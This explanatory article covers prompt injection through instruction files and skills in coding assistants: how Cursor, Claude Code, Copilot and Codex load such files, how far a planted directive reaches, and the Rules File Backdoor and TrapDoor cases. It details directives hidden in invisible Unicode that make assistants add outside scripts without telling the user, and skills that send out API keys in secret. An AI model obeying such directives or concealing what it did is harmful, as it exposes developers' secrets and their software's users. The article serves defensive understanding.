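# Poisoned instruction files and skills in coding assistants

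## Instruction files, skills and prompt injection

A coding assistant is a program in which a language model reads and edits code and can run commands on a developer's machine. Examples include Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI), GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Besides what the user types, these programs give the model certain text files from the project or the machine, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the model treats as guidance on how to work. Such a file is poisoned when someone adds text that steers the assistant toward something the user didn't ask for, such as copying out passwords or weakening the code. The assistant keeps loading the file in later sessions, and the user may never open it.

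### What happens in a session

A session is one run of the assistant. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a user types "fix the failing tests". The model calls a tool to run the test suite, and the program runs it and adds the error output to the context, which is all the text the model sees when it produces its next output. The model uses the errors to identify which source files to look for, then reads them, edits them and runs the tests again. Each result is added to the context and affects the next step. Codex uses the same cycle. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the cycle repeats until the model stops calling tools and writes a message to the user. By then, the main output is often the code it has changed on the machine.

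The assistant does all this with the user's own access. Claude Code can run any command the user could type into a terminal, including package managers and system utilities. Its permission mode determines how much it can do without asking the user. In manual mode, it asks before editing files or running shell commands. In auto mode, the default in recent versions for terminal and VS Code sessions, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it rates as risky. A developer may therefore see little of what happens between the request and the result.

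Cursor's documentation on instruction files, *Rules*, starts from the fact that language models keep no memory between outputs. Within a session, the accumulated context makes up for this. A new session starts with only the context that the program loads automatically, so the assistant has no record of corrections from earlier sessions or of which package manager the project uses.

Developers write instruction files to fill that gap. Anthropic advises them to write down whatever they would otherwise have to explain again, such as a mistake the assistant has made twice or a correction they already typed last session. The website for AGENTS.md, a format for these files, describes it as a README for coding assistants, and the sample files there contain setup commands, test instructions and code style preferences. Several companies that make assistants developed the format together, and OpenAI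 (2025) contributed it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation.

Instruction files are now common. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the top folder of 26.3% of them. Among the 89 repositories with the most stars, the share was 59.6%. The median project had 818 words of instructions, and one in ten had more than 3,000. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 files and found test procedures in 75.9% of them but security requirements in only 14.8%. It is still disputed whether the files improve an assistant's work, since the controlled studies that Zarzycki cites report mixed effects on success and cost.

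### Text the model reads and settings the program obeys

Instruction files, skills and settings files often sit in the same project, and people confuse them, but an attacker gets something different from each.

An instruction file is text that the program loads into the context as guidance. A directive is a sentence in that file that tells the assistant to do something. The model usually follows directives, but nothing forces it to. Anthropic's *Extend Claude Code* describes a line in CLAUDE.md that forbids edits to a certain file as "a request, not a guarantee".

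A skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md and sometimes scripts. At the start of a session, the context contains only a short description of each skill. The full text is added when the model selects the skill as relevant to the task or the user calls it by name. Anthropic recommends skills for procedures that would otherwise clutter an instruction file, because long reference material takes up almost no context until the skill is used. Scripts in a skill run only if the model chooses to run them.

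A settings file is a configuration file that the program applies regardless of what the model decides. It can contain hooks, which are commands that the program runs at fixed moments, such as when a session starts or after a file is edited. Developers use them to reformat code after every change or to block edits to protected files. Anthropic recommends hooks for actions that must always happen. The same reliability makes hooks attractive to attackers, who don't have to trick the model into running a command.

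| | Instruction file | Skill | Hook in a settings file |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it takes effect | At the start of a session, or when the assistant works on files it covers | When the model finds it relevant or the user calls it | At a fixed event, such as the start of a session |
| What enters the context | The full text | A description first, the full text on use | Nothing, unless the command returns text |
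| What determines the outcome | The model's reading of the text | The model's choice of skill and its reading of the text | The program, which runs the command |

Two Google security staff have proposed a wider map. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026), in *Beyond source code*, sort the files that surround a coding assistant into what executes, what instructs, what connects and what extends:

- **What executes** is project configuration that starts commands when a developer opens a folder or launches a debugger. Their example is a task file inside a supposed coding challenge, which led to code from the web running on the developer's machine. It resembled campaigns that analysts often attribute to North Korea.
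- **What instructs** covers instruction files, and they count skills here too. One skill they found directed the assistant to send API keys to an outside address under the label of maintenance, and to keep this from the user. It had gone nearly two months without a detection.
- **What connects** covers permissions, links to outside tools and services, and hooks. They describe two settings files that rerouted Claude Code's traffic, and with it prompts and source code, through a third party's server.
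- **What extends** is third-party code added to the editor or browser. The example is a VS Code extension with an old protest payload that writes an empty file.

The article advertises Google's own scanner, and its examples are single samples, which give little evidence of how common each kind is. Its classification is still useful, though hooks fit it awkwardly because they are listed under "connects" but execute commands. Poisoned instruction files and skills belong to the second group.

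### Why instruction files are a hard case

Prompt injection is text from someone other than the user that the model follows as if the user had written it. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) gives an example in which a developer asks an assistant to repair failing tests. An attacker has tampered with a test file so that the test output includes an official-looking notice that the signing key has changed, with a request to replace it in the source code. The attacker holds the replacement key, and can forge login tokens if the assistant makes the edit and the developer commits it. A rule that guards sensitive files would not catch the edit, because it changes an ordinary source file. Computer scientists call an assistant in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program that holds the user's privileges and lets someone else choose what to use them on.

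The usual defences are meant to separate instructions from data. Companies train models to be less likely to follow instructions that appear in a web page or a test log, and some add a separate classifier that flags such passages. This filtering is imperfect, but its premise is sensible because a test log shouldn't contain instructions for the assistant.

An instruction file is meant to tell the model what to do. In *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*, Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025) argue that defences that detect instructions inside data don't work for skills, because every line of a skill is an instruction. The same argument applies to AGENTS.md and similar files. Schmotz et al. add that an injection hidden in an email or a website may need repeated tuning before a model acts on it, while an ordinary sentence can be enough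 in a file that the model already treats as instructions.

The harder job is judging whether a particular directive is one the user would want, and the surrounding text gives little help. In Zarzycki's census, 80.9% of projects marked at least one rule as mandatory, and 74.0% of directives came without a reason. Language models did most of the labelling, and one human reviewer only partly agreed with them, so these figures are approximate. A planted directive that is curt and unexplained looks much like the others in the file. A file that triggers commands isn't suspicious either, since assistants are supposed to run the tests that an AGENTS.md lists. Schmotz and colleagues expect a scanner built on a language model to have the same difficulty, because it would have to distinguish sharing a file with the team from sharing it with an outsider.

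Ranking instruction sources by priority is only a partial defense. Under the AGENTS.md format, the user's chat messages override the file when the two conflict. But a directive in the file that adds a step to a task doesn't contradict anything the user typed, so the ranking doesn't apply.

Researchers and vendors disagree about how far to trust instruction files. Bouras and colleagues trust the user's request, the developer's system prompt and the user's private settings. They count everything from the repository as untrusted, including AGENTS.md and the project's skills, because any contributor can change it. The products give the same text a privileged place. Cursor puts its rules at the start of the context and describes them as system-level instructions. InfoQ (2026) reports that Codex puts AGENTS.md into the first prompt. A product probably could not adopt the researchers' view completely,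 because an assistant that disregarded the file would lose the guidance developers wrote in it.

### Who can plant a directive, and what they gain

A repository's owner can plant malicious instructions most easily, because they write the instruction files and can expect them to load on the machine of anyone who opens the project with an assistant. The owner might publish the project or send it to a job applicant as an exercise.

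To poison a project's instruction file, a contributor has to get a change accepted or already have the right to make one. Edits to these files are routine. In Zarzycki's census, 81.8% of the instruction sets had been edited at least once after they were created. Anthropic's Claude Code asks for the user's approval before a project's CLAUDE.md pulls in a file from outside the working folder, as a protection against what other people commit to a shared project. It does not ask for approval of instructions written directly in CLAUDE.md.

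Software packages can also write to instruction files, sometimes for legitimate purposes. Zarzycki found blocks of text from frameworks and development tools in 93 projects, 1.6% of those with instruction files. In 44 of them, the text came from the development server of Next.js, a web framework. The server adds a warning that the framework's interfaces may differ from what the model learned in training. A malicious package could add instructions in the same way, and they would reach every project that installs it.

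A skill's publisher doesn't need access to the project, because the user adds the skill. Schmotz and colleagues point out that anyone can build a skill, and that marketplaces may distribute it with few checks and no guarantees. A website can't edit a repository, but it can offer a download, and a downloaded file with the right name may end up in a folder that an assistant later searches.

Coding assistants also write instruction files themselves. Claude Code can generate a first CLAUDE.md on request, and it keeps notes that load in later sessions. In Zarzycki's census, 24.5% of the 106,279 commits that touched instruction files carried a mark of AI involvement, though such a mark does not show which words the assistant wrote. An assistant misled by injected text in one session can therefore leave an instruction for the next, and the change will look like routine maintenance.

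An attacker can do roughly what the user could do. The assistant can read keys and source code and send them elsewhere, or it can insert a vulnerability into code that the developer then approves and ships. A shipped vulnerability spreads the harm beyond the developer's machine to everyone who runs the software.

### Reach, obedience and persistence

Incident reports tend to conflate how widely the planted text loads, whether the assistant follows it, and how long it lasts.

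An instruction file's scope is the set of sessions, folders or files for which the program loads it. A rule for one subfolder may never load, while one in the user's personal configuration can load in every project on the machine. The details differ by product. Researchers measure obedience by the attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the assistant followed the planted directive. Persistence means that a directive or setting remains after the session that introduced it has ended.

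Because the three multiply, a weak result on one can mislead. Suppose an assistant follows a certain directive in only 5% of sessions. If the directive loads in a thousand sessions, it still takes effect about fifty times. If it stays in one developer's project for twenty sessions, the chance that it works at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The second figure assumes that sessions are independent, which is doubtful for repeated work on the same code, but a low success rate in single trials is still weak reassurance about a file that loads every day. A directive can also do lasting harm by working only once. If it steals a key, deleting the file afterwards does not recover the key.

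The program runs a hook's command whether or not the model would obey it, and attackers can use a directive to reach that point. Bouras and colleagues cite CurXecute, a flaw in Cursor catalogued in 2025, in which injected text led the model to create a configuration file for outside tools, which then led to the attacker's code running on the machine. The model had to follow the injected text only until the file was created.

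## How coding assistants decide which instruction files to load

A directive can affect a session only if the program loads it into the model's context. The program makes most of these decisions by fixed rules, before the model reads the text. The rules depend on where the file is stored and on its frontmatter, the block of settings at the top of the file. Some products first check folder trust, the user's recorded approval for loading a folder's instructions and settings.

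Microsoft's *Use custom instructions in VS Code* lists four ways to activate an instruction file in a location the program searches. The program can include the file in every request, or only when the assistant works on files that match a pattern. The model can choose the file because its short description seems relevant to the task, or the user can attach it by hand. The products below all use some mix of these methods, under different names, but handle mistakes in the settings very differently.

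### Glob patterns

Developers write file patterns as globs, which are file names with wildcards. In GitHub's examples for the command-line version of Copilot, `src/*.py` matches Python files directly inside the `src` folder, `src/**/*.py` matches them at any depth below it, and `**/*` matches every file in the project. Someone skimming the top of a rule can easily miss the pair of asterisks that makes it apply to more files.

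How often a path-specific instruction file loads depends more on how often the assistant works with matching files than on how many files the pattern matches. An instruction file whose pattern names a single file, such as a project's list of dependencies, can load in most sessions if most tasks open that file, while one whose pattern covers a folder of a thousand old reports may load once a year. Copilot's command-line program includes a path-specific instruction file only when it is working with a matching file, so even one with the pattern `**/*`, which matches every file, may not load in a session spent on general questions, though this hardly matters in ordinary coding work.

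### Cursor

Cursor keeps a project's rules in `.mdc` files in the `.cursor/rules` folder. Three frontmatter fields determine when a rule loads: `alwaysApply` (true or false), `globs` (file patterns), and `description` (what the rule is for). Cursor documents four rule types based on these fields.

| Rule type | Fields | When the rule loads |
|---|---|---|
| Always Apply | `alwaysApply` is true | In every chat session |
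| Apply to Specific Files | `alwaysApply` is false, `globs` has a pattern | When a matching file is in the context |
| Apply Intelligently | `alwaysApply` is false, `description` has text, no `globs` | When the model judges the description relevant |
| Apply Manually | `alwaysApply` is false, the other fields are empty | When the user mentions the rule by name |

In Cursor, `alwaysApply: true` takes precedence over a glob, and a glob takes precedence over a description. A rule with a glob that matches only the payments folder still loads in every chat if `alwaysApply` is true. A worm that spread through software packages left an always-on rule for Cursor.

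Other mistakes make a rule load less often than its writer intended. Cursor ignores any file in the rules folder that ends in plain `.md`. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Getting Clear About Cursor Rules*, a user reported that rules with both a description and globs appeared in the editor as "Apply Intelligently", as if the globs weren't there. This happened because the assistant had generated the globs as an indented list, and Cursor recognised them only on one line, separated by commas. This is one user's report, and Cursor may have changed the behaviour since. If it hasn't, the model decides whether to load a rule with globs in the list format, and if the rule also lacks a description, it loads only when the user names it.

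Cursor also loads User Rules, Team Rules and AGENTS.md files. User Rules are part of the developer's own configuration and apply in every project. An administrator writes Team Rules in a web dashboard and can prevent members from switching them off. Team Rules apply in all the team's repositories unless a glob narrows their scope. AGENTS.md files have no frontmatter. One at the top of a project applies to the whole project, and one in a subfolder applies to the files in and below that folder.

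Cursor merges all the rules that apply. If they conflict, Team Rules take precedence over project rules, and project rules take precedence over User Rules. A planted project rule therefore outranks a precaution in the developer's own User Rules, although the model may not always follow this ranking.

Developers can also import rules from any GitHub repository they can access. Cursor scans the repository for `.mdc` files and copies them into the project. Cursor describes this as pulling and syncing, so later changes in the source repository may also be copied into the project.

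Cursor's older format, a file named `.cursorrules`, contains free text for the whole project and offers no way to limit its scope. Cursor declared the format legacy in February 2025 but still supported it when *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues, 2026) was conducted. The study covers 12,110 of these files. Developers had never changed 67.3% of them after creating them, and 95.8% had a single contributor. Most came from small projects with one maintainer, so they are weak evidence about professional teams, but they suggest that a project-wide instruction file can go unedited for a long time.

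### Claude Code

Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md from the folder where the user launches it and from every folder above that, and joins the texts with the highest folder first. In Anthropic's example, a user who launches it in `foo/bar` gets `foo/CLAUDE.md` followed by `foo/bar/CLAUDE.md`. The search continues above the repository's root, so if a developer keeps all their projects in one folder, a CLAUDE.md in that folder loads in every project.

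A CLAUDE.md in a subfolder loads later, when the model first reads, writes or edits another file there. Developers can also keep private notes for a project in CLAUDE.local.md, which loads right after the CLAUDE.md in the same folder.

A CLAUDE.md file can import another file by its path, and that file can import more, up to four steps deep. The imported text loads together with the file that imports it. Anthropic's example imports a project's README and its package.json, which lists the project's dependencies. Anyone who can edit the README can therefore write text that Claude Code loads as guidance. Claude Code requests approval for imports from outside the project, but that check doesn't apply here because both files are inside it.

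Developers can put separate rule files in `.claude/rules`. A rule with a `paths` field loads when Claude works on a file that matches one of its patterns. A rule without that field loads at the start of every session and applies to all files.

*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) describes two opposite failures of the `paths` field, and Anthropic's documentation confirms both. A pattern over the size budget matches nothing. When the frontmatter contains a syntax error, Claude Code ignores the frontmatter and loads the rule unconditionally, as if it had no `paths`. The user can see the error only by starting the program in debug mode.

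The budget applies to braces, which are shorthand for alternatives, so `src/*.{ts,tsx}` stands for two patterns, one per file ending. Each further group multiplies the total, and ten groups of two alternatives would make 1,024 patterns. All the patterns in a rule's list share a budget of 1,000 expanded patterns and 4 MiB. If expanding a pattern would exceed the budget, Claude Code leaves it unexpanded, and its braces then match no files. Patterns without braces don't count towards the budget, so a rule can lose one pattern and still load through another. Soldani's evidence for both claims is this same documentation, so the agreement is not an independent test of how the program behaves.

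The syntax error is more useful to an attacker, because a reviewer sees a rule for one folder while the program loads it everywhere. The oversized pattern mainly endangers protective rules, because a security rule that matches nothing is missing from the session even though its file looks fine.

The documentation implies that a rule can also end up with too broad a scope when a developer copies it from another assistant. Claude Code reads only the `paths` field from a rule's frontmatter and ignores any other field without an error. A Cursor rule with `globs`, or a Copilot file with `applyTo`, has no `paths` field, so Claude Code will load it in every session.

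User-level files sit in a `.claude` folder in the developer's home folder and apply to every project on the machine. Claude Code loads them before the project's files, but neither set overrides the other, and the model may follow either when they conflict. Anthropic assumes the user wrote the user-level files, so their imports load without an approval dialog in ordinary sessions. This assumption is reasonable for contributors, who can't commit files to someone else's home folder. It is less safe for installed packages and the assistant itself, which run with the user's access and may be able to write there.

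An earlier version of Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* stated that Claude Code did not read AGENTS.md. From version 2.1.277 on, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md by default when it finds no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the launch folder or above it. A developer's user-level CLAUDE.md doesn't prevent this. The upgrade therefore made Claude Code load files it had previously ignored, even though the projects hadn't changed.

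Soldani points out that, under this rule, adding a private CLAUDE.local.md to a project that relies on AGENTS.md stops Claude Code from reading AGENTS.md, with no warning. He also found that Claude Code's hook for logging which instruction files load does not fire when the program reads an AGENTS.md in place of a CLAUDE.md.

Scope can also change during a session. When a conversation grows too long, Claude Code replaces it with a summary, a process called compaction. It then reloads the project's top-level CLAUDE.md from disk, so an edit made in the meantime can take effect before the session ends. Rules with `paths` leave the context until the model next touches a matching file. If a rule must survive compaction, Soldani advises removing its `paths` or moving it to the top-level file. This is sensible for reliability, but it gives developers a reason to choose the broadest scope.

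### GitHub Copilot and VS Code

GitHub Copilot consists of several programs that read different instruction files. According to GitHub, Copilot Chat on the website reads the repository-wide file `.github/copilot-instructions.md`, along with personal and organisation instructions. Copilot's cloud agent, which works on a task in the background, also reads path-specific files and AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or GEMINI.md. A directive in a project's AGENTS.md can therefore reach the cloud agent but not Copilot Chat on the website. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025) announced support for AGENTS.md files at the top of a repository and in its subfolders.

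Path-specific files end in `.instructions.md` and have an `applyTo` field for glob patterns. A file that looks path-specific applies to the whole repository if that field contains `**` or `**/*`. A second field, `excludeAgent`, can stop either the cloud agent or Copilot's code review from using the file. A project can use this field to give the writing and reviewing assistants different instructions, but the reviewing assistant may then never receive the instruction that led to the code it is checking.

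Copilot's command-line program looks for instruction files in the top folder of the repository, the folder where the user starts it, the folders between them, and the folders on the way to any file it is working on. It also loads user-level files in every repository. GitHub lists AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md among the files the program reads, so a directive planted in CLAUDE.md to target Claude Code also reaches Copilot users. The program combines all the files that apply and has no general order of precedence. The added text does not appear in the chat, but a command lists the files.

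VS Code can run several assistants. The program around the model, which Microsoft calls the harness, determines which instruction files load. A Copilot session therefore loads the files that Copilot reads, even if the developer picks a Claude model.

In Microsoft's older Local harness, due for removal in February 2027, an instruction file can have both an `applyTo` pattern and a `description`. The model can load the file based on the description alone, even if no file matches the pattern, so adding a description widens the scope rather than narrowing it. When both are present in Cursor, the pattern takes precedence.

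When an instruction has no effect, Microsoft advises checking separately whether the program discovered the file, whether it included the file in the request, and whether the model followed the instruction. The list of instruction files in VS Code confirms only discovery, so someone investigating a suspicious instruction can't tell from the list whether the model received it. A References section in the response, if there is one, is better evidence that the file was included.

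### Codex

Codex uses folder locations and has no glob patterns. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* sets out the order in which it gathers files at the start of a run:

1. It takes the user-level file from the Codex folder in the user's home folder.
2. It finds the project root, usually the top folder of the Git repository, and walks down from there to the folder in which it is running. It takes at most one instruction file from each folder on the way.
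3. It joins the files in that order, so the text closest to the working folder comes last and overrides earlier guidance.

In OpenAI's example, a user starts Codex in a payments folder. The context then contains the user-level file, the repository's AGENTS.md and the payments team's file, in that order.

Which instruction files Codex loads depends heavily on the folder it is running in. Microsoft points out that opening a test file in the editor doesn't change that folder. If a user starts Codex at the top of the repository and asks for a change to the tests, an AGENTS.md inside the `tests` folder does not load automatically, whereas Cursor would apply it as soon as the work reached that folder. Apart from the user-level file, Codex doesn't load instruction files from above the project root, and if it finds no project root, it checks only the current folder. A stray file in a higher folder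 is therefore less likely to load in Codex than a stray CLAUDE.md is in Claude Code.

Each folder can contain a file called AGENTS.override.md, which Codex reads instead of AGENTS.md. It is meant for temporary or local exceptions. A reviewer who opens only AGENTS.md may therefore be checking a file that Codex ignores. Users can also configure other file names for Codex to read when a folder has neither file.

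Codex stops adding instruction files when their combined size reaches a limit, 32 KiB by default. It loads files from the top folder down, so a large file at the top can keep the more specific files below it from loading. In OpenAI's example, the payments file contains a rule never to rotate API keys without notifying the security channel. That file loads last, so it would be the first left out if the limit were reached.

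Codex builds its list of instruction files each time it starts, and GitHub's command-line program must be restarted before it picks up changed instructions. If someone plants an instruction during a session, neither tool normally loads it as guidance until the next session, though the model might read it earlier if it opens the file.

### Skills

The body of a skill's SKILL.md normally loads only after the model has selected the skill from its name and description, so when a skill applies depends on the model's judgement. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) represents this choice as a function r(q, m), where q is the user's request and m is the skill's name and description. The function returns 1 if the model considers the skill relevant and 0 if it doesn't.

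The skill's author writes both parts of m. A description limited to extracting tables from PDF files will seldom match a request about a login page. One that offers help with any coding task could match nearly every request, in which case it works like a `**/*` pattern. Li and colleagues expect attackers to write descriptions that maximise the chance of selection in valuable situations. This follows from the format's design, but only experiments can establish how much a given wording raises the selection rate.

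A reviewer can work out from a glob which files will trigger a rule, but can't reliably predict from a description when the model will load a skill. The model may judge two similar requests differently or fail to select a useful skill. OpenAI's *Customization* says that clear descriptions make triggering more reliable in Codex. Cursor's "Apply Intelligently" rules are also hard to predict, because the model decides whether to apply them based on a description.

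A skill's description is in the context of every session, so a directive placed there can affect more sessions than one in the skill's body. A narrow description limits only when the body loads. No mechanism checks that the body stays within the described purpose, so a PDF skill can contain instructions unrelated to PDFs. Those instructions could even have the assistant edit CLAUDE.md, which would affect sessions in which the model never selects the skill.

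### How scope changes the odds

The same directive can sit at several levels of a developer's setup. These are the main places in each product:

| | Every project on the machine | One whole project | Part of a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | User Rules | AGENTS.md in the top folder, or a rule with `alwaysApply: true` | AGENTS.md in a subfolder, or a rule with `globs` |
| Claude Code | CLAUDE.md or rules in the user's `.claude` folder | CLAUDE.md in the top folder, or a rule without `paths` | CLAUDE.md in a subfolder, or a rule with `paths` |
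| Copilot (command line) | Instruction files in the user's `.copilot` folder | `copilot-instructions.md` or AGENTS.md in the standard places | AGENTS.md in a subfolder, or a file with `applyTo` |
| Codex | AGENTS.md in the user's `.codex` folder | AGENTS.md in the project root | AGENTS.md in a subfolder, if Codex starts in or below it |

A hypothetical developer runs 50 sessions a week across five repositories. Ten of those sessions are in an online shop's repository, and two of the ten touch its payments folder. An attacker's directive scoped to the payments folder would reach 2 sessions a week. The same directive would reach 10 if it were in the shop's top-level instruction file, and all 50 if it were in the developer's user-level file.

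Let n be the number of sessions in which the directive loads, and p the chance that the assistant obeys it in any one of them. As in the earlier example of a directive that stays for twenty sessions, the attacker needs only one success. If the sessions are independent, the chance of that is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Scope | Sessions reached in a week (n) | At least one success, p = 10% | Expected successes, p = 10% | At least one success, p = 1% |
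|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments folder | 2 | 19% | 0.2 | 2% |
| One repository | 10 | 65% | 1 | 10% |
| User level | 50 | 99.5% | 5 | 39% |

When p is small, the formula gives roughly n × p. At 1% obedience, going from 2 sessions to 50 raises the attacker's chance about twentyfold. At 10%, it rises only about fivefold, because the chance at 50 sessions is close to its maximum. At 50%, the payments folder alone would give the attacker a 75% chance. A narrow scope is therefore most valuable against directives that the assistant usually refuses or ignores. It also only delays the attack. If the payments directive stays in place for four weeks, it reaches 8 sessions, and the attacker's chance at 10% obedience rises from 19% to 57%.

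The same directive can belong in a different row depending on how the assistant loads it. If a syntax error breaks the frontmatter of a Claude Code rule for the payments folder, the rule loads in all 10 of the shop's sessions. If the developer uses Codex and always starts it in the shop's top folder, an AGENTS.md in the payments folder loads in none of them.

The formula assumes that sessions are independent, but the same model reads the same directive each time, so a refusal in one session makes a refusal in the next more likely. In the extreme case, a 10% success rate could mean that one directive in ten works on this model every time and the other nine never do. The chance of at least one success would then be 10% whether the directive reached 2 sessions or 50. If all the sessions share one unknown success rate that averages 10%, the chance of at least one success for the user-level file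 is between 10% and 99.5%, and the formula gives the upper end of that range. Real sessions probably fall in between, because the tasks vary even when the model and the directive don't.

The calculation also uses the same p at every level, which may be wrong. A directive about payment keys gives the assistant little to act on in a session about page layout, so loading it there adds less than the table implies. The count can also end early if a strange edit in one session leads the developer to the file. A directive that loads in 50 sessions a week gives the developer more chances to see such an edit.

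## The Rules File Backdoor in Cursor and GitHub Copilot

In March 2025, the security firm Pillar Security published a way to hide a directive inside an instruction file that looks harmless. Karliner (2025) named it the Rules File Backdoor in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*. The directive is written in characters that a screen doesn't display but a model can read. The attacker needs a developer to adopt the file but doesn't need access to the developer's machine.

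### The demonstration

Pillar's researchers put a poisoned rule into a Cursor project. According to SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file*, they used visible text to tell the assistant to follow best practices for HTML5 web pages. In invisible text, they told it to add a script from an outside site to the end of every file and not to mention the script to the user. To get past the model's safety training, they presented the script as a security measure required by company policy.

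The researchers then asked Cursor for a simple HTML-only page. Cursor included the outside script in the page but didn't mention it in its reply. Copilot did the same in a second demonstration. Anyone who opens such a page runs the script in their browser, and whoever controls the outside site can change the script after the page has gone live.

Only the directive was invisible. The script appeared in the page as ordinary text, and a developer who had asked only for HTML could have noticed it, so Karliner's claim that the attack goes undetected during both generation and review is too strong. The assistant's failure to mention the script matters most for developers who read its summary and skim the code, and a single extra line is much easier to miss in a change to thirty files.

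Karliner also lists directives with subtler effects, such as telling the assistant to prefer weak encryption, leave a loophole in a login check, or add "debugging" code that leaks passwords. These are plausible, but Pillar demonstrated only the script.

The demonstration shows that the attack worked on both products as they stood in early 2025. Karliner gives no success rate, so it is unclear how often the assistants obeyed. Pillar sells security products and promotes its own scanner in the article, which is a reason to doubt its estimate of the danger more than the demonstration itself. Karliner suggests that millions of people could be affected, and cites a GitHub survey in which 97% of developers used AI coding tools. That figure doesn't show how many of them copy instruction files from strangers.

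### Text that people can't see and models can read

The Unicode standard assigns a number to every character in the world's writing systems. Some of these characters are invisible when software displays the text. Most of the invisible characters have legitimate uses. For example, bidirectional markers set the reading direction where Hebrew or Arabic is mixed with English, and zero-width joiners combine several emoji into one.

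Tag characters are invisible counterparts of the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation marks. They were created to label the language of a text and are now used in some emoji. *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, a post on the security researcher's blog Embrace The Red, quotes the Unicode rule that software that doesn't support tags displays nothing for them and leaves the neighbouring text unchanged. A file can therefore contain an entire paragraph of tag characters that takes up no space on the screen. Karliner mentions zero-width joiners and bidirectional markers, but his references point to tag characters, which are better suited to writing whole sentences.

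The model receives the underlying characters, not what appears on screen, after a tokenizer has split them into the units the model processes. As the network company Cisco explains, the tokenizer separates each tag from the letter it stands for, and the model can put the sentence back together.

On GitHub, a contributor proposes a change in a pull request, and a maintainer reads the changed lines before accepting it. Karliner found that the hidden characters were invisible there too, so a maintainer could read every visible word carefully and still approve the file. A program can find the characters easily by checking their numeric codes.

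*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether five models from OpenAI and Anthropic obey invisible text, using 30 trivia questions. Each question had a visible correct answer and a different answer hidden in invisible characters. Some runs included a hint about the hidden text, and some let the model run Python code, which it could use to decode the characters.

| Condition | How often the models gave the hidden answer |
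|---|---|
| No hint, no tool | At most 1.1% |
| No hint, with the tool | 0% to 11% |
| Hint and tool, Claude Opus 4, tag characters | 100% |
| Hint and tool, GPT-5.2, zero-width characters | About 70% |
| Hint and tool, GPT-5.2, tag characters | Almost never |

The low figures without a hint may understate how well Pillar's attack works. Coding assistants usually can run code, and whoever writes an instruction file also writes its visible text, so they can put a hint there. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, about Sourcegraph's coding assistant, reports that a short visible phrase before the hidden text made the attack noticeably more reliable, though a reviewer can see the phrase and question it. Trivia questions are also a poor stand-in for an instruction file, which contains instructions the model is meant to follow.

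Graves suggests that the companies' tokenizers explain why OpenAI's models ignored tag characters. Embrace The Red attributes this to OpenAI removing the characters before the model can act on them. Either way, the same poisoned file can work on one company's model and have no effect on another's.

### Forks, templates and shared collections

Developers share instruction files much as they share code. Karliner describes an attacker posting a "helpful" rule in a forum, offering it to a popular project in a pull request, or including it in a template that others use to start new projects. Pillar found the same weakness in how public collections of Cursor rules accepted new ones, since GitHub's pull requests didn't show the hidden characters.

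Karliner writes that the file affects all future code generation once a team has accepted it. In Cursor, this is true only if the rule always applies, but a rule limited to HTML files would be enough for an attacker who wants to put a script in web pages.

A fork is a full copy of a repository, so it includes the poisoned file. If the original project later deletes the file, existing forks keep it until someone updates or cleans them. Projects started from a template also keep the file, and their owners may not know where it came from. Sun and colleagues found that many older Cursor files are never edited. A copied directive could therefore easily stay for years.

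Attackers tried the pull-request route in May 2026, in a campaign called TrapDoor. The Hacker News (2026), reporting research by the security firm Socket, describes pull requests that added `.cursorrules` and CLAUDE.md files to well-known AI projects, including LangChain and Langflow. The files contained hidden instructions for the assistant to run a supposed security scan, which would find the developer's secrets and send them to the attacker. Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026) adds that the instructions were in zero-width characters. Socket thinks the attackers were probably testing whether such files could get in through normal contributions. Neither article reports that a maintainer accepted one of the pull requests or that an assistant followed the instructions.

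### Are users responsible for the files they adopt?

Pillar reported the problem to Cursor on 26 February 2025. Cursor replied the next day that it was investigating, and on 6 March it said that the risk was the users' responsibility. Pillar sent more detail and a demonstration on 7 March. A day later, Cursor repeated that this was not a vulnerability on its side. GitHub received the report on 12 March and replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. Pillar published its findings on 18 March. The replies are described here from Pillar's account, which may leave out reasons the vendors gave.

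The vendors have a reasonable case. A developer chooses an instruction file, much as they choose a software library, and the assistant is supposed to follow it. Many websites load outside scripts on purpose, for instance to count visitors. Cursor can't determine whether a developer wants one in a particular project, and an assistant that refused to add them would be a nuisance.

Cursor's answer makes developers responsible for checking a rules file when they adopt it, but a developer can read the whole file, see nothing wrong and still install an attacker's instruction written in invisible text. To catch it, they would have to know that invisible text exists and open the file in a program that reveals it. Cursor is in a much better position to remove the hidden characters or show them to the user, because it handles every character of the file before the model receives it.

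GitHub places the responsibility later, when the developer reviews the assistant's code. This is a better defense against the demonstrated attack, because the script was visible in the page. It is a weaker defense against a subtle flaw in a login check, and it fails when a directive makes the assistant run a command, because the command can do damage before there is any code to review.

That last case later counted as a flaw in Cursor itself. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) cites CVE-2025-61592, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, for Cursor 1.7 and earlier. According to the paper, project rule files that loaded automatically could combine with permissive settings to let an attacker run commands. The entry shows that the vendor may have to fix a problem even when the user adopted the file, though it doesn't concern invisible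 characters.

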